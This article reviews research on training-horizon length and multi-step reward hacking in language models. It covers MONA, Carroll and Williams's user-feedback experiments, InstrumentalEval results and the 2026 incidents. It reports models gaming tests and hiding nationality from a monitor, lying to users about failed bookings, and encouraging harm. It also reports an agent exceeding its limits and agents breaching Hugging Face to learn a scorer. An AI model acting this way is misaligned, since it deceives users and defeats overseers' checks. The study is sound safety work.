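$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_i (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

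A language model's response can be treated as one action with a horizon of one, or as hundreds of token-level actions that each get credit for the final score. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a review, treats these two descriptions as compatible. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) sets the discount factor γ to 1 and still classes RLHF as a contextual bandit. To tell whether training is myopic, we therefore need to know what counts as a step as well as the discount factor.

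Farquhar and colleagues count an uninterrupted response as a single step, whatever its length. Proponents of myopic training don't want to set the discount factor γ to 0 for individual tokens, because the score would then train only the last token and the model would learn little more than when to stop.

Some of these steps are very long. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Training rewards all of that text based on the final answer. The model can learn to make, test and abandon plans within a response, even though the objective is myopic from one query to the next.

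An undesirable plan can also fit inside a single response. For the model that writes easy tests and then a program that passes them, Farquhar and colleagues treat the tests and the program as separate steps and score each one. If the model wrote both in one response and received one score, the program's success would also reinforce writing easy tests, even under a myopic objective. They therefore advise keeping each step safely smaller than any in which the system could do unacceptable harm. They suggest a turn of dialogue or a single web request as natural step sizes, but are unsure how small a step would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

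Tool use has the opposite effect, because it divides what looks to a user like one reply into several steps. An assistant that searches the web three times before it answers has taken four steps, since it could react to each set of results. Training that credits the first search with the score of the final answer is no longer myopic. There is good reason to assign that credit, because a search gets no reward by itself and is useful only for what the assistant does with the results.

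### Which later states does the objective give a reason to control?

The problem in the spreadsheet example depends on the numbers chosen. For a more general analysis, Farquhar and colleagues use the causal influence diagrams from *Agent Incentives*. These diagrams have three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (the quantities that the agent's objective adds up) and ordinary variables. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that one node directly affects another. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a utility.

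An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if the following holds for every optimal policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is the agent's total expected utility given its observations, $\mathrm{pa}^D$. The left-hand side is its expected utility if $X$ took the value that some decision $d$ would have given it, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. Comparing the two shows whether the decision's influence through $X$ affects expected utility.

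Let $X$ be the state of the conversation at the start of the second turn. Under the full return, the best policy withholds the full answer and has an expected total score of 1.6. If we keep its first score of 0.6 but set $X$ to the value it would have had after a full answer, the second score is 0.5 and the total falls to 1.1. Because the total changes, there is a control incentive on $X$. Under the myopic objective, the best policy gives the full answer and has an expected score of 0.8. Changing $X$ does not affect that score, so there is no control incentive on $X$.

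*Agent Incentives* proves a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when some chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper applies this test to an episode that ends at step $T$. When an agent takes action $a_i$:

- under full-return RL, it has a control incentive on all the states $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and all the rewards $r_i, \dots, r_T$;
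- under one-step optimisation, it has a control incentive on $s_i$ and the present reward, which in MONA includes an overseer's approval, but not on $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ or $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$.

In the diagram behind the theorem, an arrow runs from $a_i$ to $s_i$, so $s_i$ is the situation that the action directly affects. The proof is short. For any later step $j$ there is a chain

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

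and full-return RL counts $r_j$ as a utility, so everything along the chain passes the test. One-step optimisation removes the later rewards from the utilities. The chain still exists in the world, but it no longer ends in anything that the objective counts.

If no chain leads through a variable to a utility, the theorem rules out a control incentive on that variable, whatever numbers are chosen. If there is such a chain, the theorem shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if both replies about the spreadsheet had led to a second score of 0.5, the chain would still be there, but the assistant would gain nothing by withholding. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is.

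The theorem also depends on the diagram being right, including its assumption that later states don't affect the present reward. If users rated the first reply only after finding out whether their spreadsheet worked, the assistant would have an incentive to influence what happened in the meantime, even with a horizon of one. The rater is also part of the present step, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a one-step agent still has an incentive to make the rater believe that its action will turn out well.

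### How developers train agents

Most methods published in 2025 and 2026 for training agents give early actions credit for later results. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, and 56 of them propose a new way to assign credit. Of these, 31 deal at least partly with agents, 21 with reasoning in a single response and 4 with groups of agents. The largest developers may work differently. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, could not fully describe their own reinforcement learning procedure because parts of it are proprietary.

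Zhang gives typical lengths for episodes on common training tasks:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Simulated housework and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
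| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

On the agent tasks, the agent usually gets one reward, at the end, based on whether it succeeded, so a myopic objective is useless without another source of reward. In one SWE-bench set-up that Zhang cites, episodes averaged about 64 turns. With a single reward at the end and γ = 0, the last turn would get all the credit and the other 63 would get none. At γ = 0.9, the first turn still gets only about 0.1% of the final reward as credit, compared with 53% at γ = 0.99. Developers who want an agent to learn how to begin a long task therefore have to give early turns credit for much later rewards, or find something to reward at every turn.

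A popular algorithm, GRPO, takes the first course in the simplest possible way. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and the credit for attempt $i$ is its final reward minus the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j)$$

Every token in the attempt gets the same credit. If one attempt in four succeeds, each of its tokens gets +0.75, including those that only formatted the output, and each token in the failed attempts gets −0.25. The method works reasonably well for single responses. Zhang points out that in long episodes, dozens of correct actions after one wrong tool call on the third turn get the same penalty as the wrong call. Zhang also cites experiments in which agents trained on such sparse feedback ended up repeating the same safe behaviour.

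Researchers are still looking for better ways to assign credit across turns. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on agents that work through a computer's command line, describes this problem as "less settled" than assigning credit within a response. One approach in Zhang's survey, AgentPRM, trains a value function to predict the eventual reward from each turn, and credits a turn according to how much it raises the predicted reward. Its developers report that it needs about an eighth of the data an earlier technique needs, because it avoids replaying the environment from every turn. Another approach rewards each turn separately, using an automatic check where the result is verifiable and a language model as judge where it isn't.

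More precise credit leaves the horizon unchanged but makes it easier for training to find the action responsible for a reward. In the spreadsheet example, a value function that correctly estimated the average total as 1.45 would give withholding a credit of 0.6 + 1.0 − 1.45 = +0.15, the same as before. In a 64-turn episode under GRPO, the benefit of withholding one detail would probably be lost among the effects of the agent's other actions, whereas a good value function could isolate it. Better credit assignment should make agents more competent and, for the same reason, make multi-step reward hacking easier to learn.

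Rewarding every turn does not make training myopic if earlier turns also get credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way learns to follow a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward, which leaves room for strategies whose faults nobody detects. Zhang describes PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning whose developers argue that adding up the rewards for separate steps also lets a model raise the total with safe-looking steps that contribute nothing to the solution. PURE instead values each point in a solution by its worst remaining step.

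Some per-turn rewards depend on what happens later. In SWEET-RL, a method from Meta, the network that scores each turn has access to the right answer and everything the agent did afterwards, neither of which was available to the agent when it acted. Developers could reward each turn with this score alone, which would satisfy the formula for a horizon of one. But because the score depends on later events, the diagram would contain an arrow from later states to the present reward, which Theorem 3.1 assumes is absent.

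## Do language models trained on later rewards act to bring about outcomes?

Language models sometimes act to bring about outcomes. Over several days in July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents tried to get an automated scorer to pass them. It is much less clear that models behave this way because training credited their early actions with later rewards.

The ideal experiment would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same reward at every step, one with a myopic objective and the other with full-return RL. Any difference in behaviour would then come from the optimisation horizon. The comparisons in the MONA paper come closest to this design. Other studies change several things at once or have no short-horizon version for comparison.

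Even this test would leave some doubt, because the copy with the longer horizon would probably become better at long tasks, and a more competent model can influence more things, whatever it values. Researchers would also have to remove the later effects and see whether the behaviour changed, just as one could tell the tap assistant that the user will read only one reply.

### Rewards from people who can change

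In the spreadsheet example, the assistant raised its second score by changing what the user had to judge. A model can also change how the user judges. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this by giving a person a different reward function $R_c$ for each cognitive state $c$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action then affects both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state:

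$$P(s_{t+1}, c_{t+1} \mid s_t, c_t, a_t)$$

If the person scores each step as they see it at the time, training maximises what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward:

$$U = \sum_t R_{c_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In their main example, Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, and he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps therefore gives a total reward of −100 + 100($H$ − 1). If showing him nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories is worse over one step, equal over two, and better over any longer horizon.

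Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite problems without randomness, in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. Let $\bar r_{\text{after}}$ be the average reward per step that some policy can earn once the person has changed, and $\bar r_{\text{before}}$ the highest average that any policy can earn without changing them. If

$$\bar r_{\text{after}} - \bar r_{\text{before}} > \epsilon$$

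for some positive margin ε, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. The cost of changing someone's mind stays the same, while the benefit grows with every step. For example, if influence costs 100 and then adds 5 per step, it pays for itself after 20 steps.

A longer horizon also allows kinds of influence that take many steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, a system cannot carry out such influence during training if its horizon is too short. That is true if the episode ends at the horizon. If the conversation continues and developers only stop crediting actions for rewards beyond the horizon, the model could still produce the whole sequence by chance, but training would not reward the early steps for the result.

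A longer horizon sometimes removes an incentive. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a myopic recommender favours it and a far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues mention this as one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to avoid every incentive to influence people.

For a chat model, the effect of a longer horizon depends on where the scores come from. If users rate each reply during the conversation, the model is in the same position as Bob's recommender. But developers could train a reward model in advance and use it to score long simulated conversations, which Carroll and colleagues consider plausible. Changing the user's standards would not by itself raise the scores, because the reward model would stay the same. The danger is that the reward model would preserve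 the standards people had at the start. If a therapy chatbot were trained this way for a client who currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it would keep encouraging them, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

Ordinary RLHF also differs because people judge a response after reading it. If Bob gave his first score only after his conversion, that score would be +100, so training with a horizon of one would reward influencing him.

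### Training on users' approval

These results describe optimal policies, which a real training run may never find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find such a policy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model towards those with the highest total ratings and away from those with the lowest. Because each total covered the whole conversation, an early reply could get credit for a later rating.

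They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

| Setting | Turns | What the model learned | What raised its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | To encourage drug use, theft or violence | Immediate approval from users who wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with extreme views | Immediate approval |
| Help with a booking | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of it | Mostly immediate ratings, since users could not see the failure |
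| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To play down the risks so that the user would go ahead | Better ratings after the user had acted |

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

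Most of this manipulation needed only one turn. A model that flatters a user or lies about a booking gets its reward straight away, so a myopic objective would favour the same reply. Only the advice on risky actions was designed so that an early reply led to a later reward. The model talked the user into a risky action, the user enjoyed it, and the later ratings went up. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. Measuring how much the later ratings contributed would require training a second copy on the same conversations and giving the first reply credit only for its own rating.

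They tried horizons of up to ten steps in exploratory runs and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. But training was unstable at those lengths, and they suspect their method optimised too weakly. The result therefore doesn't show that longer horizons are harmless.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the model's behaviour was outcome-directed. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and respond appropriately to the others. When Williams and colleagues changed only the character traits in a user's description, the model's advice changed too. The advice depended on how the user was likely to react, as one would expect of a model that chooses replies for their effect. But those traits had also predicted the best-scoring reply throughout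 training, so the model may have learned to encourage gullible people without any expectation about ratings.

The model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it acts to bring about outcomes. When Williams and colleagues let the model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It often appeared willing to deceive people for their own benefit, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and warn that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

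Williams and colleagues then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Any reply that avoided mentioning the failure still received higher ratings, and the filter missed the replies that talked users out of booking. Training would have reinforced those replies even if the model had no goal, so the result does not show that the model was looking for another way to reach one.

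Models trained on one harmful topic also behaved badly on other topics in the same setting, and often in different settings. Reward hacking can therefore generalise beyond the situations where it was rewarded, even when training conversations last only one or two turns.

### Do longer conversations produce different hacks?

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) more directly compare one turn with several. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write replies as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. They measured real quality with a separate benchmark, MindEval, and counted it as reward hacking when the reward rose while the benchmark score fell.

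With single-query training, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the score from the reward model kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the undesirable patterns Baldo and colleagues had identified.

They then let the model write up to four replies in each conversation, with another language model playing the patient. They rewarded every reply with the average score of all the replies, so an early reply could benefit from a later high score. The MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward went up. The model also learned some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once or offering the patient a choice of two options.

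In this experiment, a longer horizon therefore neither prevented reward hacking nor made it look very different. But the horizon was not the only thing that changed. In the longer conversations, the model continued from its own earlier replies, and the reward model saw them too. Baldo and colleagues had expected that the reward model might then penalise repetition, which could have offset any extra hacking caused by the longer horizon. They also cannot tell from their measurements whether the model was using a strategy that works over several turns or repeating a bad habit in each one. They could separate the effects by keeping the four-reply conversations and training each reply only on its own score.

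A model trained with a long horizon may still learn to collect the nearest reward. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025), the researchers added immediate rewards for individual steps to a reward for the final outcome. The model exploited the immediate rewards while the outcome reward stayed negative. The researchers then varied the weight of the immediate rewards. This did not vary the horizon, because the model's early actions could get credit for later rewards throughout.

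Little research has examined multi-step reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists it as future work and suggests that it may be worse in long tasks, a prediction that a clean test would need to check.

### Instrumental goals during training

Other researchers test whether models pursue goals that would help with almost any later aim, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. In 2025, He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios, to study whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such goals. Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of training on later rewards, because the models also differ in size, data and many other parts of their training.

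Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided some of these differences by testing saved versions of the same open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example responses, then trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally went through reinforcement learning in which a program checked its answers to problems such as mathematics and coding. Another language model judged whether each response to a scenario showed instrumental reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues also tested a larger version at two of these points:

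| Stage of training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | – |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 22.4% |

The peak may be partly noise. With 76 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval at step 200 runs from 34% to 58%, which overlaps widely with the interval after preference training. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at step 200. The overall drop is better supported, because statistical tests on the same 76 scenarios detected it at both model sizes.

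However, Alparslan and colleagues cut off each response at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes models produce much longer reasoning, so some responses from the later versions may have ended before the model reached a plan, which could account for part of the drop.

The objective in this last stage is myopic from one problem to the next. As Alparslan and colleagues observe, checking a model's mathematical answers gives it little direct reason to gather resources or preserve itself. The low final rate fits the theory that myopic objectives don't create such incentives. But nobody trained a matching OLMo model on tasks with later rewards, and its rate might have fallen too.

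The results show that a model can express instrumental goals without having trained on later rewards, because a quarter of the smaller model's responses did so before reinforcement learning began. Benchmark scores like these must therefore be compared with those of an earlier version of the same model before they can count as evidence about the effects of reward.

### Long-running agents in 2026

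Published experiments mostly use small models and short conversations, whereas developers now have agents that work for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying to complete the task, sometimes by going outside the limits set for it. OpenAI paused internal access and restored it after adding new safeguards.

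This is an informal comparison between different models. The new model was both more capable and more persistent. OpenAI does not report a matched version trained with a shorter horizon, and its post does not explain how training assigned credit to early actions. "Long-horizon" here refers to how long the model can work, and we can't infer the optimisation horizon of its training objective from that.

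OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training the long-running model to remember them better kept its behaviour aligned for longer, so some of the unwanted actions may have come from forgotten instructions. Forgetting cannot explain all of them, because in one case the model wrote that it was working around a restriction.

The July 2026 incident is stronger evidence of outcome-directed behaviour. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents seemed to be trying to get passing scores, and to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the scorer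 worked.

The agents based their choices on what they expected the scorer to do. They wrongly thought it would check how they had reached their answers, and planned around that check. An agent that merely repeated a habit would not need beliefs about the scorer. Because their belief about the check was false, we can also see that the agents were responding to the consequences they expected rather than the ones they would really have faced.

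But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they believed it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. This would be surprising if training had taught each agent to care only about its own reward. Training could have taught them a broader goal, or they could have picked up habits of cooperation elsewhere.

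Wijk and colleagues did not investigate earlier incidents in training. The agents ran on more than one model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent internal model, but there was no matched copy trained with a shorter horizon. The incident therefore does not show which part of the agents' training led them to act as they did.

### Other explanations

Greater capability could explain much of the difference between older and newer models. A weak model may pursue the same result as a stronger one but stop at an obstacle because it cannot think of anything else to try. In the OLMo tests, the 32-billion-parameter model showed more instrumental reasoning than the smaller one both before and after reinforcement learning. Training on later rewards may also make a model better at long tasks, which may make its influence more effective. To separate this gain in ability from a change in what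 the model pursues, researchers would have to compare models with similar abilities but different training horizons.

Imitation could also explain outcome-directed behaviour, because a language model learns to predict goal-directed people before it receives any reward. A quarter of OLMo responses already showed instrumental reasoning after the imitation stage, which fits this explanation. A model that changes its plan when told an action will no longer work may still be imitating, because a person with a goal would change plans too. Researchers need to compare the model before and after training on rewards, ideally with the same prompts.

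The prompt may also supply the goal. One InstrumentalEval scenario puts the model in charge of a climate conference, tells it that its ultimate goal is to promote climate action, and asks about subtle ways to handle sceptics. Another tells the model that its boss may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful wording and other features of the framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores. They left the goals in the prompts, so the remaining variation could include a good deal of ordinary instruction-following.

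The agents in the July incident had also been given the goal of passing their tasks, and many had accidentally been given impossible ones. An agent that took its instructions too literally might look for another way to pass, even if it hadn't learned to value reward. Developers could test this by explicitly allowing the same agents to report that a task is impossible and seeing how many still try to get a passing score.

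The user-feedback experiments are less open to these objections. Williams and colleagues began with a model that rarely behaved harmfully, and its harmful behaviour increased as they trained it on ratings while keeping the settings the same. Neither the original model's capabilities nor its imitation of people can explain the increase, and they did not instruct the model to seek high ratings. This is strong evidence that reward caused the behaviour, but most of the reward was immediate. The 2026 incidents involved much longer tasks, and reward's contribution to them is still unknown.

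METR wants independent investigators to address that gap. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Finding such a run would suggest that its rewards contributed, but developers would still have to repeat it with a shorter horizon to learn whether the delay in reward mattered.

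## Can a model be trained one step at a time and still pursue long tasks?

A model trained one step at a time can in principle pursue long tasks if an overseer judges how much each step will help later. Without those judgements, one-step training on a task with a single reward at the end would credit only the last step. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the overseer is a person or another model that estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. Training rewards each action according to that estimate, regardless of what happens afterwards.

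### Approval in place of later rewards

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a similar idea in 2014, which he called approval-directed agents. An approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it, whereas a goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to lead to the best result. Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training objective for language models and tested it.

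MONA also grew out of process supervision, in which developers reward the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast host Filan in June 2025 that some researchers had once used "process supervision" to mean exactly what became MONA. By 2025, he explained, the term usually meant rewarding each step but still training on the sum of those rewards, which is full-return RL with more frequent rewards.

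In full-return RL, the best action in state $s_i$ is the one that maximises the present reward plus the value $v$ of the state it leads to:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}[v(s_{i+1})] \big)$$

MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval, $r^A$. The reward that the task itself gives for the action is $r^I$:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big)$$

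Both formulas include information about the future. In full-return RL, it comes from the rewards that later steps produced, which Farquhar and colleagues call "foresight-via-optimization". In MONA, it comes from the overseer's forecast, made without seeing the result, which they call "foresight-via-reward".

The dripping tap shows what difference this makes. The marks for the assistant's three possible first replies are the same as before, and the approvals are invented too:

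| First reply | Mark now | Mark next turn | Full return (γ = 1) | Approval | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate instructions | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Clarifying question | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| False alarm | 3 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Full-return RL rewards the question and the false alarm equally, because each adds up to 12. The overseer can see why a question would help, and approves of it. The estimate of 6 is too low, but high enough to make the question the best choice. The overseer can withhold approval from the alarm because nothing about it seems likely to help with the tap, without knowing that frightened users give high marks or even that the alarm is false. This protection would fail if the overseer predicted the high mark on the next turn and approved of the alarm for that reason.

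In practice, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent complete whole episodes, cut them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and then apply an ordinary policy-gradient update:

$$g_{\text{MONA}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r^I_t + r^A_t - b_t\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The approval replaces the sum of later rewards in the full-return formula. No action gets credit for finishing the task, but a series of approved actions can still finish it.

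Approval can come from a person's score, a reward model, a language model that applies written principles, a prediction market or a whole research project. The overseer might ask whether an action would help if the overseer had to complete the task alone. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to ask how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, since people can judge many plans they could not have devised or carried out. The approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. In one of their experiments, reward hacking returned when they based approval on simulated outcomes.

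### Easy tests and hard tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with full-return RL in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods had the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward in the second step counted towards the action in the first.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement through training. They used 649 short Python problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

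In the first step, the model writes ten tests, and a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores them from 0 to 1 on whether they are valid and correct. The grader's instructions do not mention coverage, so ten copies of one easy test can score well. In the second step, the model writes the program, and its main reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the program score, so under full-return RL, most of the credit for writing tests depends on how many of them the program later passes.

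Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, varying the random seed. Full-return RL reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on held-out tests that the models had not written.

In the transcripts, both agents wrote better code after 300 to 400 training updates, but the full-return agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. After about 500 updates, the full-return agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

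A penalty on long programs probably made this worse. Returning the list unchanged and sorting it got the same result on the easy test, but with a penalty of 0.002 per character, returning it unchanged scored 0.016 more. Later in training, the full-return agent mostly wrote programs that returned a constant. Both agents had tried easy tests during training, but only the full-return objective reinforced them.

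The experiment shows that MONA removes the pressure towards easy tests, but this doesn't fully explain why the agent wrote good ones. Filan objected that if the first step rewards only correctness, easy tests earn as much as thorough ones, so nothing stops a MONA agent from writing them. Lindner replied that the model initially tends to write reasonable tests, and MONA adds no pressure to change this. Lindner added that the model that scores the tests probably also gives thorough ones slightly higher scores, despite its instructions. Lindner considers this realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd, but the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

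### Loan applications

In the second setting, the same model reads an invented loan application, summarises it, and then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. It is supposed to ignore nationality. Another model reads the summary and penalises any mention of nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that ignoring nationality costs reward. They marked an applicant for acceptance if income exceeded expenses, reversed 30% of these labels at random, and then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Cash flow therefore predicts the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. A right decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the highest average reward without nationality is

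$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Over five seeds per method, MONA reached roughly this limit and full-return RL exceeded it, which should be impossible for an agent that ignores nationality. Both agents incurred almost no penalties from the monitor. To check the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The full-return agent's score fell sharply while the MONA agent's hardly changed, so nationality had come to affect the full-return agent's decisions.

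The monitor's approval contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. The result therefore seems to come mostly from the shorter horizon.

Filan asked why the MONA agent did so well at the second step even though nothing in the first step rewarded a useful summary. Lindner pointed out that the applications contain only about five to ten relevant facts and that the summary has no length limit, so the agent can repeat nearly everything. He would expect worse decisions if the applications were long and the summaries short. Developers would then have to approve of summaries for including the right information. Long tasks need that kind of guidance, and this experiment hardly tested it.

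### Two boxes and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues used a toy world to study longer sequences because language models were too hard to train on them when the project began. In Camera Dropbox, an agent moves around a grid, usually 4×4, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along that row towards the hole. The agent gets +1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The researchers want it to push in one box, at which point the camera detects the box and ends the episode.

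The agent can do better by first pushing a box into the camera's line of sight. The camera then misses the first box going into the hole, and the agent can push in both. An honest solution earns at most 1. Episodes last at most 50 moves, so two boxes earn at least 1.5 even after every penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon from 1 move to 50. They used value iteration, which calculates the best action for every arrangement of the grid, so the results do not depend on what an agent happens to try. They based approval for each action on the reward that a policy that pushes in exactly one box could expect afterwards. That policy gains nothing from a blocked camera, so setting up the hack earns no extra approval.

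With a horizon of one and this perfect approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon increased, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack took few moves and eventually from all of them.

Because a real overseer would make mistakes, the researchers also added random noise to the approval. In one version, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as large as the reward for a box. An agent with a horizon of one then did the task less reliably, but a longer horizon could make up for the poor approval. Lindner recalled to Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 moves still gave good behaviour with noisy approval, while agents with shorter horizons were incompetent and those with longer ones hacked. The safe range shrinks as the overseer gets worse, because more noise raises the lower limit but barely affects the upper one, which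 depends on how many moves the hack takes.

Further tests support this account. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. When the researchers removed approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. It still hacked less than with very noisy approval, presumably because noise sometimes raises the reward for a move that begins the hack.

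MONA could reduce hacking by leading the agent to explore honest strategies, or by not reinforcing the hack even when the agent finds it. To distinguish these explanations, Farquhar and colleagues took a neural network that already hacked every time and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack and pushed in one box. Better exploration could not explain this, because the agent was hacking from the start.

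In a fourth environment, agents trained on the full return ended up behaving like those trained with MONA. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained on the full return to take turns winning at tiny prices. These agents tried this and exchanged hints about their limits, but they ended up bidding each other up to those limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers blame a difficult training set-up. Agents can therefore fail to learn a strategy even when a longer horizon rewards it.

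The other three environments were designed so that multi-step hacks would appear and be easy to recognise. The results show that MONA can prevent such hacks, but give little evidence of how often they would occur elsewhere. Lindner told Filan that nobody would really build a coding agent the way the first experiment did, and that he most wanted to see realistic demonstrations. The evidence on long tasks is weaker still, because the language models took only two steps each and the 50-move agent learned from an overseer whose approval came from a policy that already had the right answer.

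### Hacks that fit inside one step

A MONA agent can still cheat if cheating takes only one action. When given thorough tests, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and printed the expected output, without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with the same penalty on length, since a program with a special case for each test is long. They had to notice the hack before they could choose a remedy, and MONA is meant to make that unnecessary for hacks that take several steps.

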